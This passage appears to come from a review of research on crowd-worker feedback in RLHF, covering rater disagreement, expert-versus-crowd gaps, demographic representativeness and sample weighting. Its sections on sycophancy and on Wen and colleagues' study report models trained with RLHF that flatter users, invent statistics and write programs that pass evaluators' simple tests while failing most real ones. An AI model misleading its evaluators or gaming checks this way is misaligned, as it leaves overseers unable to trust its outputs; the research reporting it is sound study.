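Ordinary reward models failed to identify which comparisons divided workers. Given one diverging comparison and one on which workers agreed, they picked out the diverging one slightly less than half the time, even after training on every worker's label instead of the majority's. They could have learned to give both replies nearly equal scores when workers were evenly divided, but they didn't. The version with a spread identified the diverging comparison 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and predicted workers' choices as well as an ordinary model. On HelpSteer2, the version that predicts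 all five scores did best, at 64.8%, though it predicted workers' choices correctly 65.9% of the time, against 68.3% for an ordinary model. Both versions improve on ordinary models at finding disagreement, but they are still wrong more than a third of the time, so they can't replace asking several people.

A developer who knows that users are divided still has to decide what the chatbot should do, so researchers tend to go back to combining the answers into a single number. In their own case study, for example, Kraus and Kroll wanted to choose between two filters for blocking controversial questions to a workplace assistant. They asked 80 people on Prolific whether each of 50 questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was low (alpha was 0.21), but they averaged the answers, found that most questions leaned towards "yes", and chose the stricter filter. However, someone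 can think that a question calls for an opinion and still want the assistant to answer it. The 50 questions also all came from the 988 that only the stricter filter had blocked, and none from the 23 that only the other filter had blocked, so the study could hardly have revealed what the stricter filter missed.

### Modelling a jury

A 60–40 split doesn't show who is on each side. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that predicts how each worker would rate a new comment. It bases each prediction on the comment's text and what it has learned about the worker and the groups they belong to. A developer specifies a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of races and political views. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the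 100 averages.

The jury model, which predicts how individual people would rate a comment, was trained on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment for toxicity from 0 to 4. On new comments, a standard model missed an individual's rating by 0.90 points on average. Adding the person's race, gender and politics reduced the error to 0.81, while adding information from that person's own ratings reduced it to 0.61. The jury model also narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups. The standard model's average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the jury model.

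Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries, and analysed the juries that 16 of them designed. The proportion of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic, mostly on comments that had already divided the raters. Part of that change may come from the model's greater accuracy, because Gordon and colleagues compared the juries with a standard classifier, not with a jury drawn from the original pool.

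The method needs many ratings, a record of who gave each one, and personal details about every rater. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might be able to recover those details from the data. They also had to discard about 4% of the requested jury seats because the pool had too few people with the specified combination of traits. Predictions for people in such small groups rely more heavily on the ratings of others.

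A developer who chooses the jury can protect a group that majority votes ignore, or can get a decision the developer wanted anyway, so Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition. The jurors never see or discuss the comment they supposedly vote on, and they can't object to the votes predicted for them, though Coyne counts jury learning as a case of workers exercising authority. The predicted votes are typically off by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

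## When workers' approval departs from expert judgement and correctness

Workers can agree with one another, so that their scores are reliable, while judging something other than what the researchers wanted to measure. This seems to have happened with the 1,600 summaries whose crowd scores Narayanan found to be reliable. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) produced them by having 16 systems summarise the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five Mechanical Turk workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The workers had each completed at least 10,000 approved tasks and earned about $12 an hour. The experts had all written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis.

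Narayanan compared the two panels and found that the workers' average scores were almost useless for predicting the experts'. The two averages correlated at 0.006 for consistency, 0.040 for coherence, 0.052 for fluency and 0.072 for relevance. But one worker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, and the workers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did at first, with an alpha of 0.49 against 0.41.

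One article was about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. One summary of it included the claim that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary 2.0 for consistency, while the workers gave it 3.4. The experts gave a faultless summary of the same article 5.0 on all four qualities, and the workers gave it between 3.4 and 3.8.

### What the summary scores varied with

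Narayanan also tested what made the scores go up and down, using the share of variation that a grouping explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between group averages}}{\text{total variation}}$$

If the groups are the 16 systems, a high value means some systems consistently scored better than others. Random scores would give a value slightly above zero, because group averages differ a little by chance.

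| Scores | Share explained by the system | Share explained by the article |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| Workers' average | 0.006 to 0.012 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Experts' average | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |

Researchers use the dataset to compare systems, but the workers' scores contain no detectable information about which system is better. The scores do vary with the article being summarized, perhaps because workers gave higher scores when they found the story itself clear or interesting.

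However, after allowing for chance, the article explains only 5% to 10% of the variation in the workers' averages, while the reliability of those averages implies that over 80% of the variation reflects agreement among the workers. Most of that agreement concerns individual summaries, and its basis is unknown. Length doesn't explain it, since it correlated with the workers' scores at no more than 0.09. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that workers formed an overall impression and repeated it on all four scales. If so, that impression should at least resemble the experts', but the correlation between the two was only 0.068.

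Workers also scored each summary only once, whereas the experts saw one another's scores and reconsidered the largest differences in a second round, which raised their alpha to 0.71. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a language model that took no part in the second round gave scores that correlated at 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the workers'. A clerical error could explain the gap. If the workers' scores had been attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the workers would still agree with one another, and their scores would still depend on the article but not on the system that wrote the summary. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published agreement figures, but this mix-up would not have changed those figures.

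Narayanan does not settle on a cause and warns against concluding that crowd work is poor. The case is much stronger evidence that agreement can't establish validity than that workers judge summaries badly.

### Translations

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) made a cleaner comparison, because crowd workers and professional translators used the same scale, from 0 to 6. Both groups rated ten sets of translations from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, all from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Human translators had written three of the German sets and two of the English ones. A separate group of professionals marked every error.

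Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked one of the two human translations seventh and gave first place to a machine system that the professionals had ranked seventh. The workers barely distinguished the translations, giving seven of the ten sets average scores between 5.03 and 5.11.

The crowd did much better on English to German, where its ranking of the ten sets has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the professionals' ranking on the same scale, compared with about 0.34 for Chinese to English. The competition's official English to German ranking, by a mix of researchers and translators, correlates with the professionals' at only 0.47. On this language pair, crowd workers with a clear scale came closer to the professionals than supposedly better-qualified people using a different procedure.

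This complicates one of Freitag and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that crowd workers prefer literal translations, and cite a human translation that had been deliberately reworded as much as possible. The professionals ranked it third and the crowd workers ranked it fifth, but the researchers and translators ranked it last.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that the studies supporting crowd evaluation of translation tested older systems, so their findings may not apply to better ones. Garbled sentences are easy to spot, but noticing that a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning requires comparing it with the original. Errors in chatbot replies similarly become harder to notice as models improve.

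### Length and a confident tone

Workers who can't easily check a reply may judge it by its style. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that workers' quality ratings rose with length until replies became repetitive. Longer replies may have been more informative, so this is weak evidence of bias, and their experiment on tone is more convincing.

Researchers had language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides under hidden instructions. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Workers on Prolific then marked errors in the replies. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 replies themselves.

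| Hidden instruction | Replies workers marked as factually wrong | Replies the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative replies, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they checked only about 60 replies for each instruction, so their percentages could easily be off by ten percentage points. But a gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for the small sample to explain.

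Carelessness doesn't obviously explain this either. In the first part of the study, the researchers included some replies written for a different request, and workers rated these below the other reply over 97% of the time. But workers also marked the misplaced replies as less factual, even though putting a true statement in the wrong conversation doesn't make it false. A bad overall impression seems to have influenced their answers to the specific questions.

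Workers were supposed to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but the pay of £0.60 for each pair of replies left little time for this. Median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two replies.

Combining the answers may also have hidden some errors. In the first part of the study, the researchers took the most common of four workers' answers and averaged ties. They used a similar set-up for the experiment on tone. If each worker independently spotted 30% of the false replies, the detection rate from the combined labels would be only about 22%.

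Perceived assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Workers may reward confidence, or good replies may also sound confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

### References nobody checks

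References can make a reply look reliable in the same way. Bai and colleagues' workers often preferred replies with broken web links, and their reward model made similar mistakes. In the worst example, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One reply admitted ignorance, while the other claimed to quote a government website and gave the total number of electors as 270. There are actually 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward model gave the second reply a much higher score.

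Anthropic's researchers had written both replies as a test, and the reward model had been trained only on replies written by models, so the example was unlike its training data. Still, on each of the three test items where it was most confidently wrong, the reward model made the same mistake of scoring a thorough-sounding reply with misleading information above an honest admission of ignorance.

### Agreement with the user

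Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human labels encourage it. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from these features.

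The model predicted 71.3% of choices in new data, about as well as a large reward model. All else equal, no single feature changed workers' probability of choosing a reply by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Workers also preferred truthful replies, so the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

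The analysis didn't separate those cases from ones where the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction for three datasets. An AI grader assessed whether the user's claims were valid and how strongly each reply endorsed them. The researchers then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable reply from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The Anthropic labels came from crowd workers, the Chatbot Arena labels from visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots, and the Community Alignment labels from annotators in five countries.

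| Comparisons | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User's factual claim is valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User's moral or interpersonal claim is invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

*Lead of the more agreeable reply, in percentage points.*

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which undermines the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They also mention an earlier study of four datasets by Cheng and colleagues, in which preferred replies were only slightly more sycophantic.

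Crowd workers had little preference for agreement when the user was in the wrong or the stakes were high, whereas Chatbot Arena visitors had their strongest preference in those cases. This may be because workers make up personal dilemmas for a fee and have no pride at stake, while visitors may be describing real quarrels. If so, crowd labels understate how much real users reward flattery. This is a guess, because the datasets also contain different questions and replies from different models. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't adjust for other qualities of the replies, and on Chatbot Arena the more agreeable reply may have come from the better model.

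Training a model to maximise reward could amplify a weak preference in the labels. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot. As they selected replies more aggressively for high scores, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

### Training a model to win approval

If people approve of convincing errors, RLHF may train a model to produce them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing the same models before and after training on two tasks with known answers.

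For question answering, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. The evaluators were 35 Upwork freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them, and earned $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

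For programming, ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. They chose this substitute because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among the evaluators themselves.

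| After RLHF | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by evaluators | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Correctness | Hardly changed | Hardly changed | Hardly changed |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

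With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Their approval rate rose by only 6.0 points, while their error rate rose by 15.6. If correctness didn't change, they must have rejected more correct answers as well as approving more incorrect ones, and those rejections make up nearly a third of the additional errors.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the untrained model's, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of its "statement and statistics", which the model had invented. The untrained model also made up evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

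On the programming task, wrong programs became harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators on the two question-answering set-ups and for 90% on programming, so the effect wasn't due to a few gullible people. The evaluators didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often, so the problem was what they had originally rewarded.

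The programming result is less surprising than the other two, because a model rewarded for passing simple tests will write programs that pass them. The researchers chose that reward because evaluators used such tests. The result shows what would happen if a reward model copied the evaluators' habits faithfully, but no reward model learned those habits from the evaluators' labels.

### More time or more expertise

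In the three minutes allowed for the question-answering task, an evaluator reading 250 words a minute could read only about a fifth of the passage and had to trust the model's argument for the rest. Even before RLHF, evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time. Wen and colleagues defend the time limits as realistic because people often spend about a minute comparing chatbots on public websites, but they did not vary the limits or the evaluators' skill.

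More time would almost certainly help on these questions, because the dataset's correct answers came from people who read the passages without a time limit. But better training labels may not be enough. The task-specific reward model had learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit, and the language model trained with it still misled evaluators who had only three minutes. Mistaken judgements can come from both the people who provide the training labels and the people who later use the model.

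The evidence on expertise is harder to interpret, because experts usually also get more time and a better procedure. Hosking and colleagues found many more errors than their workers did, but they also checked more carefully. In Freitag and colleagues' study, professionals used the same scale as the crowd, which makes the comparison fairer. The professionals' advantage was large for Chinese and small for German.

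Agreement among experts doesn't prove they are right either. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) used three experienced raters instead of crowd workers, partly because of Fabbri and colleagues' results. Average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86 after a second round. But in that round the raters had to discuss any scores that differed by two or more points until they were within one point of each other, so agreement would have risen even if they had settled on the wrong scores.

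### Reward models as the standard

It is too expensive to have experts check a dataset with more than a hundred thousand comparisons. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) instead used eight reward models that did well on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. For each comparison in Anthropic's data, they counted how many of the eight gave a higher score to the reply the worker had chosen.

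| Reward models that agreed with the worker | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The first two rows, where a majority of the reward models disagreed with the workers, make up just over 25% of the dataset. Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign of serious quality problems. The figure looks less alarming beside Anthropic's own check, in which researchers disagreed with workers on about 37% of a sample.

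To find out who was right, three people relabelled 160 comparisons, 40 from each row of the table. They could also answer that both replies were good or that both were bad. Where all eight models had opposed the worker's original label, the three annotators usually opposed it too. In one such case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the worker preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog to one that suggested a bed and toys. When most of the three annotators also opposed the worker's label in this group, the label was a clear mistake 64% of the time.

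Counting all of the 18.7% in the second row as unreliable labels, however, exaggerates how often workers made errors. In the harmlessness data, the annotators often found both replies bad, for instance because both gave usable advice on cheating in an exam. A worker choosing between two such replies can't really be right or wrong. Other disagreements were matters of taste, such as whether a chatbot should answer immediately or ask a question first.

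The reward models are also poor at detecting biases that they share with people. They score well on RewardBench by predicting which replies people prefer, and they may have learned from the same kind of data to give confident or lengthy replies higher scores. If a worker chooses a polished falsehood and all eight models also score it higher, the comparison ends up in the most trusted group. Agreement among the eight models is also weaker evidence if they learned from similar data, just as adding workers doesn't help when they all make the same mistake.

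Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that all eight models opposed and removed the harmlessness comparisons with low agreement. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 requests, but GPT-4o was the judge, so the result shows that following AI preferences produces a model that another AI prefers. Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83%. However, each model was tested on data from its own version of the dataset, and the cleaning had removed many of the hard-to-predict comparisons.

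Reward models are more useful for finding labelling mistakes than for deciding which labels are correct. Yeh and colleagues suggest that workers, who would still make the decision, recheck any label that all the models contradict. In this dataset, that would be only 7% of comparisons. They also recommend a "both are bad" option, which would have prevented many of the arbitrary choices.

### Where workers match experts

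On some tasks crowd workers come much closer to experts or to the truth, as they did on OpenAI's summarisation project and with the short robot and Atari clips. Even Hosking and colleagues' workers did well on errors that were visible in the reply. Their agreement score was 0.94 for whether a reply refused a reasonable request, compared with 0.64 for whether it was factually wrong. They also marked irrelevant material about as often as the researchers did. Workers marked it in 3.9% of authoritative replies and researchers in 5.3%, while both groups marked it in 14.6% of cautious replies. The two groups may not have marked the same replies, but their rates differed far less than they did for factual errors.

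Researchers can sometimes break a hard judgement into easier ones. In the Pyramid method, experts list the facts a good summary should contain and check which of them appear. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) adapted this method so that crowd workers checked one fact at a time instead of giving an overall score. The paper tested the approach on 40 topics, each summarised by more than 20 systems. Agreement between the systems' crowd scores and the experts' Pyramid scores rose as workers checked more facts, and levelled off at about 32 facts per topic.

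A worker can tell whether a summary mentions a particular fact by reading the summary, without knowing what makes a good one. But someone has to decide which facts matter, and checking for listed facts wouldn't catch false statements, so a summary that included all 32 facts and one invented claim would still get full marks.

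## Whether crowd workers represent the public

Crowd workers have to resemble the public if a study uses their answers to report what the public thinks about questions such as how offensive a joke is, or whether a chatbot should take sides on abortion. Experts can't look up the answers to these questions, though they can check whether a summary contains an invented fact.

A sample of crowd workers can come to differ from the public at three points. First, people who join a crowd-work platform differ from the rest of the country, if only because they have internet access, spare time and a reason to want small payments. Second, members who take a particular task differ from those who skip it. For example, a warning about hateful content may put off the people who find such content most upsetting, so a study of harm would miss their views. Third, workers who pass the screening differ from those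 the researchers remove.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives enough detail to measure how screening changed its panel. The researchers had 123 people in the US, 62 women and 61 men, judge the safety of 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They then dropped 19 people for signs of careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Fourteen of the 19 were men, which left 57 women and 47 men. Those men may well have been careless, and keeping them would have added noise, but the final panel was less evenly split between women and men than the original.

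### Who the workers were

In their review of research on human feedback, Kirk and colleagues found that only nine of 50 papers on steering large language models documented their workers well, for instance with a demographic breakdown. Most of the 50 used fewer than 100 workers. The reviewers describe the typical worker as a US-based English speaker aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree, and call the result "the tyranny of the crowdworker". They object that these workers are unlike the public and that there are so few of them, with a handful often supplying most of the labels.

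That profile doesn't fit every project. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered OpenAI's survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and only 17% were American. Nine were aged 25 to 34, seven had a master's degree and none was 65 or older. The group didn't represent the public of the United States or any other country. In its 2022 paper on LaMDA, an early chatbot, Google also acknowledged that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among its workers. Across these descriptions, the workers' youth and education are more consistent than their nationality.

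Kirk and colleagues add that reliance on such workers has introduced political and religious biases into models, citing a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues. That evidence is indirect, because a shift in a model's stated views after training on human feedback doesn't show that the choice of workers caused it. Testing that would require training on a different panel's feedback.

### A direct comparison with the public

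*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) gave the same survey to three groups of Americans. The survey company Qualtrics recruited 743 people to match the US census on gender, age, race, region and household income. Another 755 came from the crowd-work platform Clickworker, and 175 worked on AI. Everyone picked the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. They then rated how much particular values mattered in settings such as a bank predicting who will repay a loan, and said which should take priority when two values conflicted.

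| Task | Crowd workers compared with the public | AI practitioners compared with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Picking five values | Also favoured safety, privacy and performance, but picked accountability less often | Picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often, and safety and performance less often |
| Rating importance | Slightly lower for accountability, fairness, transparency and autonomy | Lower for privacy, safety, accountability, fairness and transparency |
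| Resolving conflicts | Similar on four of five conflicts, but different on performance against fairness | Leaned more towards fairness over performance, though not clearly so after adjustment for background |

Jakesch and colleagues conclude that crowd workers' priorities largely match the public's. This is true of how the two groups ranked values, but less true of how they rated them. On a scale from 0 to 1, workers rated fairness 0.06 lower than the public did, which is about a quarter of one step on the five-point scale respondents used. AI practitioners rated it 0.057 lower, so crowd workers were no closer to the public on this value than practitioners were.

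The public was almost evenly split between performance and fairness. The paper's text says that crowd workers were less likely than the public to choose performance, but the sign in its regression table indicates the opposite. The study therefore shows that the two groups differed on this conflict, but the direction of the difference is unclear.

The census-matched sample is an imperfect benchmark too. Jakesch and colleagues removed everyone who failed more than one attention check, which cut that sample by 31%, from 743 people to 516, and the crowd sample by 20%. The remaining 516 may no longer match the census. Both samples also included only people who agreed to take an online survey, so comparing them can't show whether people who never take such surveys think differently. And two groups that agree safety matters may still disagree about which chatbot replies are unsafe.

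The results still suggest that, on most values, a cheap online survey would give a company a better guide to public opinion than its own staff's instincts. Practitioners were twice as likely as the public to lean liberal (52% against 26%), and the researchers estimate that this explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness.

### How much a worker's background matters

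Groups of raters can differ sharply on whether a single conversation is safe. In one DICES conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 36% of the 25 White raters called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The researchers chose this conversation to illustrate their point, and with so few raters, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

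Across the 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the paper's analysis, ratings did not clearly vary by race alone. Combinations of traits mattered more. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, and that South Asian women were more likely to. Some groups are tiny, and a finding that Indigenous raters are especially sensitive to severe harm depends on ten people. The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but the text and a caption give opposite directions for it.

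Other studies found modest gaps. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had 262 people rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters, while women and men barely differed.

*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,000 workers from Mechanical Turk and Prolific about pairs of similar comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. Workers said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. Workers aged 38 or over were less likely to accept unequal treatment than younger workers (odds ratio 0.85), and those whose education ended with high school were less likely to accept it than those with a degree (0.79). If 40% of the comparison group accepted unequal treatment, these ratios would put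 the figure at 36% for older workers and 34% for the high-school group. Race, gender and LGBTQ+ identity had no clear effect on workers' own opinions. The study selected pairs that had divided earlier raters, so the gaps may differ for ordinary content.

The same workers also guessed what the average American would say, and their guesses varied with background at least as much as their own opinions did. The odds of predicting that the average American would accept unequal treatment were 1.25 times as high for LGBTQ+ workers as for others, and White and non-White workers' guesses also differed. Asking an unrepresentative crowd about "most people" therefore doesn't remove the influence of who is answering.

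Nevertheless, very little about how any one person will answer can be predicted from their background. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets, including DICES and Pei and Jurgens's. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same item, or more than 1.7% in DICES. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

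*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings in five datasets. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved predictions for people the model had not seen in training. For people it had seen, those traits helped a little, but an ID number helped much more. The traits helped mainly when a rater had a unique combination of them, so the model was using the combination as a kind of ID. Gordon and colleagues' jury model similarly gained more from a person's own ratings than from demographic details.

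*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) reported more success. Demographic details and answers to survey questions each improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%, and together they improved them by 22%. Such a detailed profile may come close to identifying a person, so part of the gain could have the same cause as in Orlikowski and colleagues' study.

These weak predictions are compatible with a skewed average. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and 65% of one group and 55% of the other call a reply harmful. The national figure is 60%. Knowing which group someone belongs to explains only about 1% of the variation in individual answers:

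$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.01$$

But a panel drawn entirely from one group would miss the national figure by five points. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that averaging makes group differences easier to see. In their tests, demographic profiles did not help trained language models predict individuals, but cut the mean squared error of the predicted panel average from 0.120 to 0.075. Some of that improvement may come simply from more varied predictions. A model given no profile tends to predict the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, so its averages tend towards 0% or 100%. Even meaningless profiles might spread the predictions out, and a test with randomly shuffled profiles would show how much of the improvement this explains.

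The PRISM data show how much a ranking of models can change when only some people's ratings are counted. Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models using all participants' ratings, then using only those from particular regions. One small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Chance accounts for some of these shifts, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a great deal.

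They then simulated letting small panels of Americans pick one model for the whole country. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that the full US sample liked less than those chosen by panels of 100 representative people. Panels of 100 White people chose slightly better for the sample as a whole but left non-White participants worse off, which a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed. No model was most people's favourite, since even the most popular had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown beside three others.

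### Correcting a skewed sample

Researchers can deal with a known imbalance before or after they collect answers. In quota sampling, they decide in advance how many people to recruit from each group and stop accepting members of a group once its places are full. In post-stratification, they take whoever comes and then weight each group's answers by its share of the population:

$$\text{estimate} = \sum_g W_g \, \bar{y}_g$$

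Here $W_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population and $\bar{y}_g$ is the average answer of the workers in that group.

Suppose a sample is 80% group X and 20% group Y, and that 70% of the workers in X and 40% of those in Y approve of a chatbot's reply. The raw approval rate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64%. If the population is split evenly between the groups, the weighted estimate is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55%. The nine-point correction is the excess share of group X in the sample (30 percentage points) times the gap in approval between the groups (30 percentage points). If the gap were only ten points, the correction would be three points, so a lopsided sample distorts the raw rate little when the groups nearly agree.

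Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Each answer from group Y now counts four times as much as one from group X, so a sample of 1,000 is about as precise as an evenly weighted sample of 640. Quotas avoid this loss but take longer to fill when few members of group Y use the platform.

Both methods assume that the workers in each group answer as the rest of the group would. Suppose they don't:

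| Group | Share of population | Approval among workers | Approval in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Y | 50% | 40% | 30% |

True approval is 40%, but the weighted estimate is still 55%. Quotas would produce the same estimate, because they would recruit the same kinds of workers. Weighting can also make an estimate worse. If the workers in X were typical of their group but 54% of everyone in Y approved, true approval would be 62%, closer to the raw 64% than to the weighted 55%.

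The ratings Jakesch and colleagues collected are evidence that crowd workers differ from other people in the same demographic groups. The 0.06 gap on fairness remained after the researchers adjusted for gender, ethnicity, age, education and political leaning, so weighting by those traits would not have removed it. The gap was small, but questions about chatbots could produce larger ones. About 84% of PRISM's participants had already used a language model by late 2023, either directly or inside another product. Workers who spend their days online may well be more used to AI than other people of the same age and education. Researchers could also weight by experience with AI if they knew how common it was in the population.

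### Effects and levels

Despite these problems, experiments on online workers often give the same results as experiments on national samples. Coppock (2019), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, compared the two in 15 replications and found similar effects. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples*, examined 27 pairs of original studies and replications and found that most treatments changed the answers of different kinds of people by similar amounts. This helps explain why the choice of sample mattered little.

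An experiment compares randomly assigned parts of the same sample. Anything unusual about the workers is present in every part, so it cancels out if the treatment affects them as it would affect anyone else. Suppose adding a doctor's warning raises the share of workers who call the fasting plan harmful from 60% to 70%, and would raise the public's share from 40% to 50%. The experiment gives the correct effect for the public, ten percentage points, even though the workers' share is 20 points too high both with and without the warning.

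Many claims in alignment research are about levels, such as a claim that 64% of workers prefer one chatbot to another. Randomising the order of the replies removes a bias towards the first reply, but it doesn't make the workers' tastes match the public's. A claim about an effect, such as that an AI-written critique helps people find more errors, is more likely to hold beyond the platform. It may still fail if the critique helps experienced internet users more than other people.

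### Recruiting for representation

Kirk and colleagues tried to recruit more widely for PRISM than earlier projects had. They used British and American samples that Prolific had matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere so that workers from a few countries wouldn't dominate. Some imbalance remained even in the matched samples. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, but they were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all took part in English.

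For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), Meta's researchers surveyed the public separately from collecting training data. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the survey in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The national samples matched each population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US on race too. Participants chose among four replies to everyday requests. Some of the replies expressed opposing values, such as religious comfort or secular advice for someone grieving. People within each country differed widely in which values they preferred.

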